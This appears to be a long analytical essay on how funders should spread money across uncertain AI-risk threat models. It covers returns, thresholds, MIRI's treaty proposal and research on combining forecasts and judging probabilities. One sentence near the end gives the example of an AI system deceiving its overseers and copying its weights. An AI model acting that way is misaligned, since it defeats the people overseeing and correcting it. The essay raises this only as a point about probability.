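Hedging loses little when the options have nearly equal expected value. If a funder thinks three threats have a 34, 33 and 33 percent chance of being the real one, splitting her money evenly gives up only 2 percent of the expected value of spending it all on the likeliest, and it guarantees that a third of her money goes to the real threat. If she values that assurance at all, she may as well split the money.

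### Logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of the money spent on a line of work adds the same amount of good. If w is the weight of a threat (its probability multiplied by the stakes) and a is the share of the budget spent on it, the value of that spending is w × ln(a), and one more dollar adds value in proportion to w/a. The best split makes w/a equal for every threat, because otherwise a funder could gain by moving a dollar from a threat where w/a is lower to one where it is higher. Each threat's share of the budget should therefore equal its share of the total weight.

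If threats A, B and C have equal stakes and probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they should therefore get 50, 30 and 20 percent of the money. At an even split, another dollar would do 2.5 times as much good on A as on C, so she should move money from B and C to A until the shares match the probabilities.

The funder ends up hedging even though she uses only one perspective. She puts her best guess for each probability into a single model and accepts the result. Only the best-guess planner, who acts as if A were certain, still gives everything to A.

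The stakes matter far more than the exact split. With logarithmic returns, moving from an even split to 50/30/20 helps about as much as increasing the budget by 7 percent. But if catastrophe C would be ten times as bad as the others, the weights become 50, 30 and 200, and C's share rises from 20 to 71 percent.

### How fast returns diminish

Logarithmic returns are one case of a general rule. If the value of another dollar is proportional to 1/a^η, with returns diminishing faster when η is higher, then the best shares are proportional to w^(1/η).

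| Returns | η | Best shares for A, B and C (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Estimate for GiveWell's top charities | 0.38 | 74.1 / 19.3 / 6.6 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Steeper than logarithmic | 2 | 41.5 / 32.2 / 26.3 |

The 0.38 comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. A comment in the discussion of *against much financial risk tolerance* reports the figure and explains that a 10 percent rise in annual spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 3.8 percent. The figure is for charities that repeat known programmes, such as handing out bednets, so it is weak evidence about research.

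For research, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", which he expects to hold roughly in any field with many dissimilar problems. American drug approvals, for instance, have grown about linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had noticed the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be better. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors, which fits a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones, though he isn't sure that counting contributors measures progress well. AI safety is a young field, so the square-root row probably fits it better than the logarithmic one. In that row, the most likely threat gets a larger share of effort than its share of the probability.

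Anders Sandberg simulated the square-root case in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* With two scenarios of known probability, an even split earned 0.71 on average, while favouring the likelier scenario earned up to 0.8 and beat the even split three times out of four. Sandberg had expected the opposite, sharing Robin Hanson's view that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities are. According to the table, Hanson's view is right only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically or if other people have already crowded into the likely scenarios.

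Sandberg then replaced the probabilities with random guesses unrelated to the truth, and the even split became best. This result depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. Someone whose guesses are noise has no reason to think one scenario likelier than another. With constant returns, any division of the money would then have the same expected value, and an even split would only make the result more predictable. With square-root returns, the even split is best because the first dollars spent on each scenario do the most good. When Sandberg mixed the true probabilities and the noise half and half, it was again best to favour the scenarios that looked likely, about as strongly as when he knew the probabilities.

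### What cluster thinking adds

A cluster thinker can arrive at a broad spread without considering returns. Suppose a calculation gives threats A, B and C weights of 100, 10 and 1. With logarithmic returns, a funder who trusts it will split her budget about 90/9/1. A cluster thinker who finds the calculation too speculative limits its influence on her decision and ends up with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If she divides the budget in those proportions, the split is 50/33/17. This moves 40% of the budget away from A, though nobody has learned anything new about the threats or the value of the work.

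The rating method alone can have this effect. Karnofsky wrote in his 2014 GiveWell essay that the organisation rated options on roughly a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). On such a scale, no cause can score more than five times as high as another on any criterion, even if the best estimate is that it is 100 times better. He admitted that GiveWell looked into more kinds of cause than any single, settled view of what matters would seem to justify.

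With logarithmic returns, there is some case for compressing the weights, because hedging too much wastes less of the budget than hedging too little. If 100:10:1 was right after all, the 50/33/17 split does as much good as a correct split of 68 percent of the budget. If 3:2:1 was right and the funder split the money 90/9/1, she does as much good as a correct split of 53 percent of the budget. With square-root returns this advantage disappears, because choosing the best split for the wrong weights wastes about 27 percent of the budget either way. With constant returns compression shouldn't change anything, since A has the highest weight in both sets and should get all the money.

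The funder could also treat the two sets of weights as rival models, give each a 50 percent chance and average them. With logarithmic returns, this gives a split of about 70/21/9, and anybody can check the calculation because it uses a single model. A cluster thinker who goes straight from ratings of 3:2:1 to a 50/33/17 split has skipped the question of returns. Her split may still be good, but only because her rating scale happened to produce a good one.

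### Other funders

The 50/30/20 split applies to all the money in the field, so one funder's best split depends on what the others do. Suppose the others have already put 80 units into A and 10 into each of B and C, and she has 10 more to give. With logarithmic returns, another unit is worth 0.5/80, or about 0.006, on A, but 0.03 on B and 0.02 on C. Although she thinks A is the most likely threat, she should give 8 units to B, 2 to C and none to A, which spreads the field's money more evenly.

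Hanson defended his choice to work on whole brain emulation by comparing it with standard AI. He estimated that perhaps 100 times as many people worked on standard AI, and he doubted that standard AI was 100 times as likely.

### The value of learning

Even with constant returns, a funder should spread some money early if she will learn from it where the rest should go. In the 50/30/20 case, putting everything on A is worth 0.5. If she could find out for certain which threat is real by spending a fifth of her budget, she would have 0.8 of it left to put on the right one. She should be willing to spend up to half the budget to learn this. But if the research could only move her probabilities to 40/33/27, it would not be useful, because she would fund A anyway.

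Sandberg also simulated learning, in a form closer to the weak case. Effort spent on a scenario improves the estimate of its probability, and the funder then reallocates the remaining money. He found this "surprisingly inefficient" because the research used up money and the better estimates improved the final split only a little. He concluded that when estimates are hard to improve, it is better to spread the effort evenly and get on with the work.

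Karnofsky argued for cluster thinking partly because it helps people learn. In his experience, people who rely on sequence thinking settle on a best guess and act on it, and the few parameters that dominate their models, such as the value of colonising space, are often the hardest to learn about. Cluster thinkers see many close calls, any of which a little research might change. His rule for speculative ideas was to bet on them if the bet would lead people to test and improve them and wouldn't crowd out better ones. Someone with few resources may then make only a few bets, while a large funder can hedge by backing several causes at once, even if the assumptions that favour one contradict those that favour another.

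### Threats that are separate dangers

The discussion so far has assumed that exactly one threat is real, but humanity may instead face several separate dangers and have to survive them all. In an example from Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, three causes of extinction have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves a 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.43 = 0.077 percent chance of surviving them all. Suppose a funder can take a total of 30 percentage points off these risks. If she spends everything on the largest, survival rises to 1.24 percent. If she takes 18.5 points off the largest and 11.5 off the next, it rises to 1.81 percent. Spreading does better even though returns on each risk are constant, because surviving one danger helps little when another will probably kill everyone.

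Reducing one risk makes reducing the others more valuable, but this effect nearly vanishes when the risks are small. A commenter told Elga that if survival is already likely, the gains from reducing each risk just add up. With risks of 5, 3 and 2 percent, taking one point off any of them raises the chance of survival by between 0.92 and 0.95 points. So someone who thinks every AI threat is nearly certain to kill everyone has a reason to spread effort that someone who thinks the threats are small doesn't have.

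### Risk aversion

Risk aversion can justify hedging when outcomes come in degrees, because a risk-averse donor prefers saving 40 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 100. But if the only two outcomes are catastrophe and survival, anyone who prefers survival should choose whatever makes it most probable. Under constant returns, that still means putting all effort into A.

A commenter on work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied alternatives to expected value, made a related objection. In economics, risk aversion comes from the falling value of extra consumption, so it isn't clear what the idea means for losses other than money.

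A funder can still be averse to having made no difference. If she backs only A, there is a 50 percent chance that her money will be irrelevant, and spreading it removes that chance. This preference is about her own role, and acting on it makes everyone else somewhat less safe.

### Returns with a threshold

All of these cases assume that a little effort does a little good. Suppose instead that a line of work has no effect until it gets some minimum share of the budget, and then has its full effect. If that minimum is 60 percent for each line, the 50/30/20 split achieves nothing, while putting the whole budget into A gives a 50 percent chance of stopping the real threat.

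| Share of the budget each line needs | Lines the funder can complete | Chance of stopping the real threat | Same chance with a 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 20% | 3 | 100% | 100% |

When thresholds are low, hedging makes more sense, but not in proportion to the probabilities. If each line of work needs 30 percent of the budget, the funder should give 30 percent to each of the three. A proportional split would give A 20 percentage points more than it needs and leave C unfinished.

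In practice nobody knows the threshold. Cotton-Barratt studied problems that stay unsolved until spending reaches a difficulty D and are then solved completely. He assumed that even the order of magnitude of D is unknown. Research questions are his main example, and he thought political lobbying might also qualify. If D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a low bound x and a high bound y, the chance of success after spending z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Each doubling of spending then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so uncertainty about the threshold makes expected returns logarithmic.

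The logarithm begins only at x, which changes the advice for small budgets. This table shows the chance of stopping the real threat when his formula is applied to A, B and C, with difficulties somewhere between 1 and 100 units.

| Budget | All on A | A and B, split 5:3 | All three, split 5:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 units | 25.0% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| 30 units | 36.9% | 47.6% | 51.5% |

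A funder with less than about 5.8 units should put everything on A, one with between about 5.8 and 12 units should split the money between A and B, and one with more should fund all three. Funders with identical beliefs but different budgets can therefore be right to back different numbers of threats.

Cotton-Barratt warned that the formula fails when part of the cost is known. A project with a predictable component costing 1,000 units can't succeed for less, however uncertain the rest is. For example, raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million in a pandemic won't get a new vaccine to billions of people.

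### Bridges, walls and MIRI's treaty

People in AI safety call the two sides of this disagreement bridge thinking and wall thinking. *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a 2026 post, compares safety work to two kinds of construction. Each brick makes a wall a bit better, but a bridge is useless until it is finished. Its author, who has worked on standards for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI systems, counts that as wall work because it seems helpful even without a full account of how it would save the world. Bridge thinkers start with the outcome they need and reject any work that can't achieve it.

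The post's example of a bridge is the international treaty that MIRI wants. Since 2023 MIRI has tried to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to the post, MIRI believes that anything less would be insufficient. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its position on AI governance calls the "Off Switch and Halt" path the best way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft agreement. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

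If MIRI is right about the threshold, a weaker law is worth having only to the extent that it makes the treaty more likely. Suppose a grant to the treaty campaign lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points, after accounting for the low chance of a treaty. A grant of the same size for mandatory safety testing lowers it by 0.5 points if partial measures work without a treaty, and by nothing if they don't. The testing grant is better if the chance that partial measures work is above 36 percent. Both sides can use this calculation, and they disagree about whether the chance is that high rather than about how to reason. A funder who gives substantial weight to both views is uncertain about the threshold, and so has reason to spread some effort.

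Commenters on the post came to a similar conclusion. One argued that priorities depend on how much each unit of effort would reduce risk from where the field is now, and that the total level of risk doesn't settle them. The frame that fits a project can also change over time. If researchers can't learn anything useful about AI systems until their tools for looking inside them are much better, small improvements to those tools are worth nothing today. Once the tools are good enough, there is plenty of easy work to do with them.

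The treaty may need many small contributions first. MIRI's plan depends on monitoring advanced AI chips, which governments could start doing before they agree to halt anything. One defender of walls pointed to the Paris Agreement, a legally binding treaty that hasn't solved climate change and was made possible by thousands of minor contributions, including the design of instruments for measuring gases in ice cores. The example supports both sides, since a bridge thinker can reply that Paris was too weak to count as a bridge.

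### Partial wins and missing paths

The terms "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking" also come up in arguments about partial policy wins. One person described this as their biggest disagreement with people they had talked to at an effective altruism conference. The others would ask whether a particular policy or technical win mattered at all unless something harder also happened. This person thought the harder thing probably wouldn't happen, but that the win was still worth having because there were plausible stories in which it mattered a great deal.

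Somebody correctly replied that a sequence thinker could agree with all of this, since any way the win could help by itself belongs in the model. Leaving it out can make the win look much less valuable than it is. Suppose the harder thing has a 10 percent chance of happening and the model assumes the win is useless without it. The model then gives the win 0.1 of its full value. If the win would also do its job in 15 percent of the cases where the harder thing fails, this fraction rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, more than double.

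The visitor's side answered that sequence thinkers can include such paths but tend not to, because they like simple models with too few causal links and so mistake helpful steps for necessary ones. The critic suspected that this claim rested mostly on impressions, and neither side offered evidence about how often sequence thinkers make this mistake. The dispute is also separate from the question of hedging, since a funder who adds the missing path may decide to put her whole budget on the partial win.

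### Hedges that work against each other

Spreading money over several threats assumes that work against one doesn't make another worse. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, questioned this in July 2026 in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict access to powerful models and the research behind them, while fear that a few people will seize power is a reason to give AI to as many people as possible, with more openness about how governments and AI companies use it.

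Suppose restricting access cuts the risk from misuse by 2 points and raises the risk of a power grab by 1.5, while wide distribution cuts the risk of a power grab by 2 points and raises the risk from misuse by 1.5. A funder who hedges by paying for both spends twice as much and lowers the total risk by 1 point, when two measures without side effects would have lowered it by 4. Some policies can't be combined at all. For example, a company can't both publish a model's weights and keep them secret.

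Backing opposite strategies can do harm as well as waste money. A donor might fund an AI company because it promises to build the technology more safely than its rivals, and also fund a campaign to stop the race. Both grants could be mistakes, but it's hard to see how both could be good. Hedging protects her only if she can be confident that each option does no harm.

Barak suggests looking for work that helps in most scenarios. He lists better technical safety and alignment, stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, laws that stop governments from using AI for surveillance or power grabs, and good AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. If the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, he guesses that the cause will be what he calls a "hot mess" of economic pain, lost trust and international tension, with no single culprit. A hedge made up of targeted projects would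 then do poorly, because each would be aimed at a disaster that didn't happen in the expected form. General work, such as programme G, might still do some good.

The same test applies to his opposition to broad restrictions. He worries that a pause in AI development could concentrate power or entrench the leading companies, but he thinks governments should consider one if they can verify it. Someone who believes that misaligned AI is by far the most likely disaster would accept those side effects for a large enough reduction in that risk. She can't decide how to weigh the measures just from the fact that they conflict.

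### Short deadlines and small communities

One strategist writing in 2026 argued for spreading effort despite expecting AI to advance quickly, which might seem to favour concentration because it leaves less time to learn and change course. The strategist adopted a forecast that gives a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030. On that timeline, the people who will make the decisions are largely known, but it is still hard to predict whether there will be a war over Taiwan, who will control the US Congress and how the government will get along with AI companies. An international pause might be a good plan in some of those futures and hopeless if the United States and China are fighting each other. The strategist therefore wants a portfolio in which some work, such as transparency rules for AI companies, helps in many futures and other work, such as methods for verifying a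 pause, is vital in a few.

The better argument for spreading effort is that some work takes a long time to prepare. If verification methods take three years to develop, someone has to start before anyone knows whether governments will want them, and a short deadline makes that more urgent. Unpredictability alone doesn't justify spreading effort, for the same reason that it didn't under constant returns. The writer also expects different people and organisations to specialise, so the field can have a portfolio without any one of them dividing its own effort.

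One defender of the effective altruism movement's focus on AI argued that the movement, with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, is too small to hedge much. It therefore makes sense to bet on one very important problem that nobody else is working on effectively. In this view, wanting more hedging amounts to wanting a bigger movement. Critics replied that the money might have done more against other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that some AI safety strategies could increase the risk.

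A small group choosing between causes has good reason to concentrate on one. Governments and other donors cover most of the world's problems, so the group hardly changes how much good the next dollar does in any of them, and its returns are nearly constant. This argument fails within AI safety if hardly anyone else does effective work on the problem. A group of a few hundred people is then most of the field, and the second hundred people on one threat model will add less than the first. The group should therefore spread out over several threat models, unless each line of work needs so many people that the group can staff only one.

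### When cluster thinking concentrates effort

Cluster thinking can also lead a funder to put all her money in one place. If she funds only the top option, compressing the weights from 100:10:1 to 3:2:1 makes no difference, because the same option stays on top. And when every perspective supports the same threat model, cluster thinking gives her no reason to doubt the choice, even if the perspectives agree only because they share a source.

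Deferring to convention pushes in the same direction. Karnofsky thought that someone who knows little about a subject should assume the existing consensus is hard to beat, just as an amateur trading stocks should assume the market is. He accepted that this "regression to normality" can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs. Applied to AI risk, the principle first implies that donors should leave the subject alone. Once experts and large funders have settled on one threat model, it implies that newcomers should back that model and be suspicious of its rivals.

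Suppose ten funders have equal budgets, and each consults expert opinion, the record of past grants and the choices of respected donors. All three favour threat A, so every funder gives everything to A. Each grant adds to the record the next funder consults, which makes A look even better supported. The field has put nothing into threats B and C, which together are as likely as A. A funder who used a single model with logarithmic returns and checked where the money had gone would give hers to B and C.

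## What experiments show about combining forecasts and breaking questions into steps

In a 2014 essay on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky argued that cluster thinking resembles the prediction methods that work, a claim that can be tested with other people's data. He wrote that successful systems in finance, software and political forecasting generally combine several models and limit the weight of any one model that contradicts the others. If one component differed from the rest by a factor of 10^10, he argued, the most likely explanation would be a coding error. He also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who worries whenever his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'.

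Researchers have studied combined forecasts for more than fifty years. Psychologists have also tested whether people estimate better when they answer a question twice or break it into steps. The evidence for combining forecasts is good, but the evidence is much weaker for limiting how much an uncertain argument can influence a decision, which is the distinctive part of cluster thinking.

### Averaging forecasts

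Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) than either original set.

*Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) gives Bates and Granger's formula for combining two forecasts. It is the two-forecast case of the rule for correlated errors that Colin Rust supplied to Karnofsky. Unlike the funder comparing programmes T and G, Bates and Granger could calculate the uncertainties and the correlation from past forecast errors.

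Clements also reworks an example from the 1969 paper, in which two models forecast an index of gas, electricity and water output for each year from 1950 to 1965. One model assumes output grows by a constant amount each year, and the other assumes it grows by a constant percentage.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Constant amount | 263.3 |
| Constant percentage | 84.4 |
| Even average of the two | about 110 |
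| 16 percent constant amount, 84 percent constant percentage | 78.8 |
| Constant percentage, corrected each year for its average past error | 77.0 |

The 16/84 mixture beat the better model by 7 percent, but its weights were calculated from all sixteen years of errors, so nobody could have used them at the time. An even average, which needs no hindsight, did worse than the better model alone. The mixture worked mainly because one model's forecasts tended to be too high and the other's too low, and a forecaster who noticed her model's bias could get the same benefit by correcting it. The best result in the table comes from a single model.

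Most studies support combining more strongly than this example does. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) reviewed over 200 works and called the results "virtually unanimous". Combining improved accuracy whether the forecasts came from judgement, statistics or economic models. His bibliography includes exceptions, such as a study by Ahlers and Lakonishok in which economists' consensus forecasts for ten economic variables did not improve on simple models. In Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001), equally weighted averages cut errors by about 12.5 percent across 30 comparisons, with a range from 3 to 24 percent. That is the gain over a typical component forecast, and someone who already knew which component was best would gain less.

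Clemen also discusses an objection that a sequence thinker might raise. If several models together forecast better than any one of them, a single model that uses all their information should in theory be possible. He answers that more complicated models don't always forecast better in practice.

The largest test is M4, the fourth in a series of forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s. It compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, had errors almost 10 percent smaller than those of the benchmark, a simple combination. The runner-up combined eight methods, using weights that an algorithm had learned. Elaborate weights can therefore improve accuracy when there are thousands of similar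 series to learn them from.

With less data, a plain average is very hard to beat. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on each method's past accuracy ought to do better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that even some promising complicated methods lost their clear advantage over the plain average once the data included a financial crisis. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues say one likely reason is that estimating the weights introduces errors. Clemen reports that weights allowing for estimated correlations did worse than weights that ignored them. So the forecasting record supports consulting several perspectives, but it gives little support to weighting them by a funder's guesses about their robustness, since even weights calculated from past errors often do worse than equal ones.

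### What averaging leaves out

A plain average doesn't limit the influence of extreme estimates. Suppose five perspectives put T's advantage over G at −1, −1, 0, 2 and 1,000. The average is 200, and the last estimate alone determines that result. The median is 0, and the average without the highest and lowest estimates is 0.33. Both stay the same if the last estimate rises to a million.

Medians and trimmed averages are therefore the forecasting methods closest to sandboxing. However, they ignore extreme estimates even when these are well supported, whereas Karnofsky would let a robust one count. Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether the mean or the median forecasts better, but one study they cite favours trimming when individual forecasts vary a lot, as estimates of AI risk do.

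Averaging can also be too cautious. Clements describes an argument Granger made in 1989 about forecasters who share some information but also have private information. Suppose five reviewers would all value a project at 10 based on their shared information, and each has also found a different further benefit worth 2. Each estimates 12, so the average is 12, but the project is worth 20. Getting the right answer requires multiplying the average by five and subtracting the shared estimate four times (60 − 40). Averaging works when reviewers disagree because they make different mistakes, but it underestimates when they know different things.

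The studies also combine forecasts by a rule, which cluster thinkers usually don't do. Armstrong defines combining as averaging independent forecasts by a rule that others can replicate, whereas Karnofsky says he finds it very hard to explain how he weighs his outside views against each other. Clemen describes psychologists who built regression formulas to imitate individual experts, using the same information the experts had seen. On new cases the formulas almost always beat the experts. This suggests that a cluster thinker should write down her weights and calculate her conclusion from them, rather than leave the final step to judgement as Karnofsky does.

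### Asking yourself twice

In a passage from Silver that Karnofsky quotes, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that people he calls foxes can do in their own heads what others would need a group to do. Experiments on the "inner crowd" test a simple version of this idea.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), and registered their plan in advance. This table shows mean squared errors, and the effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

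| Study and timing | People | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% | 0.28 |
| Replication, at once | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Original, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% | 0.34 |

Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess of one's own is worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, or a third as much if it is made three weeks later. The benefit of averaging a person's two guesses held up well in the replication, but the extra benefit of waiting did not clearly hold up, since the gain over the first guess was 50 after three weeks and 48 when the second guess was made at once.

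Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to date historical events, then to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy more than it did for people who simply answered twice. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with other measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about the method.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, tested the same instruction on 285 people who estimated the lifespans, brain weights and other properties of ten animal species. A second group made estimates for two similar animals they knew well, then used them to revise their first answer. Averaging the first and second answers cut this group's errors by 2.6 to 3.9 percent, a larger gain than for people told to assume their first answer was wrong. When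 the researchers trimmed the most extreme fifth of participants at each end from the averages, the order reversed and every gain was below 2 percent. Under all the instructions, averaging with a stranger's first answer worked better than averaging with one's own second answer, winning about 50 percent of the comparisons to about 43 percent.

Knowledge can remove the benefit of averaging one person's repeated estimates. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging a person's own estimates helped untrained people but not those who had done 12 practice trials with feedback, because the trained people gave nearly the same answer every time. Averaging across different trained people still helped. An expert on AI risk who consults several perspectives of her own may therefore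 gain little, and a second expert with different sources would probably help more.

Gomilsek and colleagues also asked for a range around each estimate that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The ranges contained it about a third of the time, and reconsidering barely helped. If the errors followed a bell curve, people underestimated their uncertainty by a factor of about four. In Karnofsky's rule, an estimate whose u is four times too small gets sixteen times too much weight. This distorts the combined estimate only when some people are more overconfident than others, such as when the person who built a causal chain is more overconfident than the person who compiled the track record.

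### Foxes and hedgehogs

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades. He used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. He took the labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often the events happened. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. The experts' qualifications, experience and politics made little difference to how well they forecast.

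Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs is the best-known evidence on Karnofsky's side, but using it that way has three problems. Nobody assigned the experts to think like foxes, so something else about the foxes may explain their accuracy. Simple statistical extrapolations beat even the foxes, which supports the outside view more than it supports weighing many perspectives. Hedgehogs also differ from sequence thinkers, because hedgehogs trust one theory too much, whereas a sequence thinker can give moderate probabilities to every step of her model.

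Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues later ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament paid for by the US intelligence services' research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for several hundred questions about world events. This time the researchers assigned people at random. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent, measured by the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. The training covered base rates, averaging over several sources and common errors of judgement, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

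Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the volunteers. Open-minded thinking, the trait closest to being a fox, correlated with accuracy at only about 0.1. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with accuracy at about 0.2.

The project's best method of combining forecasts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent, so that an average of 70 percent might become 80 or 85. The reason for the push, as in Granger's argument, is that each forecaster knows something the others don't, so when they lean the same way, they jointly have better grounds for confidence than any of them has alone. Sandboxing has no equivalent adjustment. A cluster thinker who finds five partly independent, individually weak reasons to fund T and counts them as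 weak support overall would be making the mistake that the forecasting adjustment corrects.

### Breaking a quantity into parts

Sequence thinking relies on splitting a question into pieces, which helps with some questions but not others. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, and the other answered smaller questions that led to the same quantities. The second group made more accurate estimates, especially on the subjects people knew least about.

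In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition, or breaking a problem into parts, had improved accuracy on the nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on the six others. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

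Breaking an estimate into parts helps more when the direct guess is very uncertain. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, and someone replaces it with four numbers to multiply, each typically wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 9. But if the direct guess is typically wrong by only a factor of 2, and each of the four parts by a factor of 1.5, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.25, which is slightly worse than the direct guess. If all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 81 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

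In the invented table for programme T, the final figure was a 0.0012 chance of averting a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable intuition for a probability that small, so breaking it into steps probably helps. The 0.4 chance that T addresses the right threat is not extreme, and someone who knows the field can judge it directly, so breaking it into seven steps could easily make it less accurate. The experiments are only loosely comparable, because their extreme answers were very large numbers and the parts were things people knew something about, such as a country's population. The steps in an argument about future AI may be as unfamiliar as its conclusion.

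### Why a chain can look too likely

People are bad at combining probabilities in their heads. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red than on drawing one from a bag that was half red, although the chance of seven in a row is only 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Most also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed both mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and don't adjust it enough.

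A coherent story can also make a combination of events seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe asking 115 professional forecasters in 1982 about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47 percent. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

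When a threat model describes how an AI system deceives its overseers and copies its weights, each added detail makes the account more convincing but, as a matter of logic, less probable.

### Why a list can add up to too much

Listing possibilities has a different effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States, and splitting a category into its parts raised its judged probability. On average, the students attributed 32 percent of deaths to unnatural causes. When they judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, their estimates were 32, 10 and 11 percent, a total of 53. The true figure was 8 percent, so the split made the answer worse. For natural causes, the split made the answer better, because the single estimate was 58 percent and the separate ones totalled 73, against a true figure of 92.

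Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge a hypothesis A against its alternative B as

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Naming the ways in which A could happen reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have missed, so s(A) goes up. Later work by Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) qualified this. When the named examples were unusual ones, the judged probability could fall, so a list of far-fetched routes to disaster may have the opposite effect.

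In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people account for possibilities that a list omits. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. People assigned 7.8 percent to the last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with three of the other branches removed. "All other problems" now included the missing causes, so its share should have risen to 46.8 percent, but this group assigned it only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

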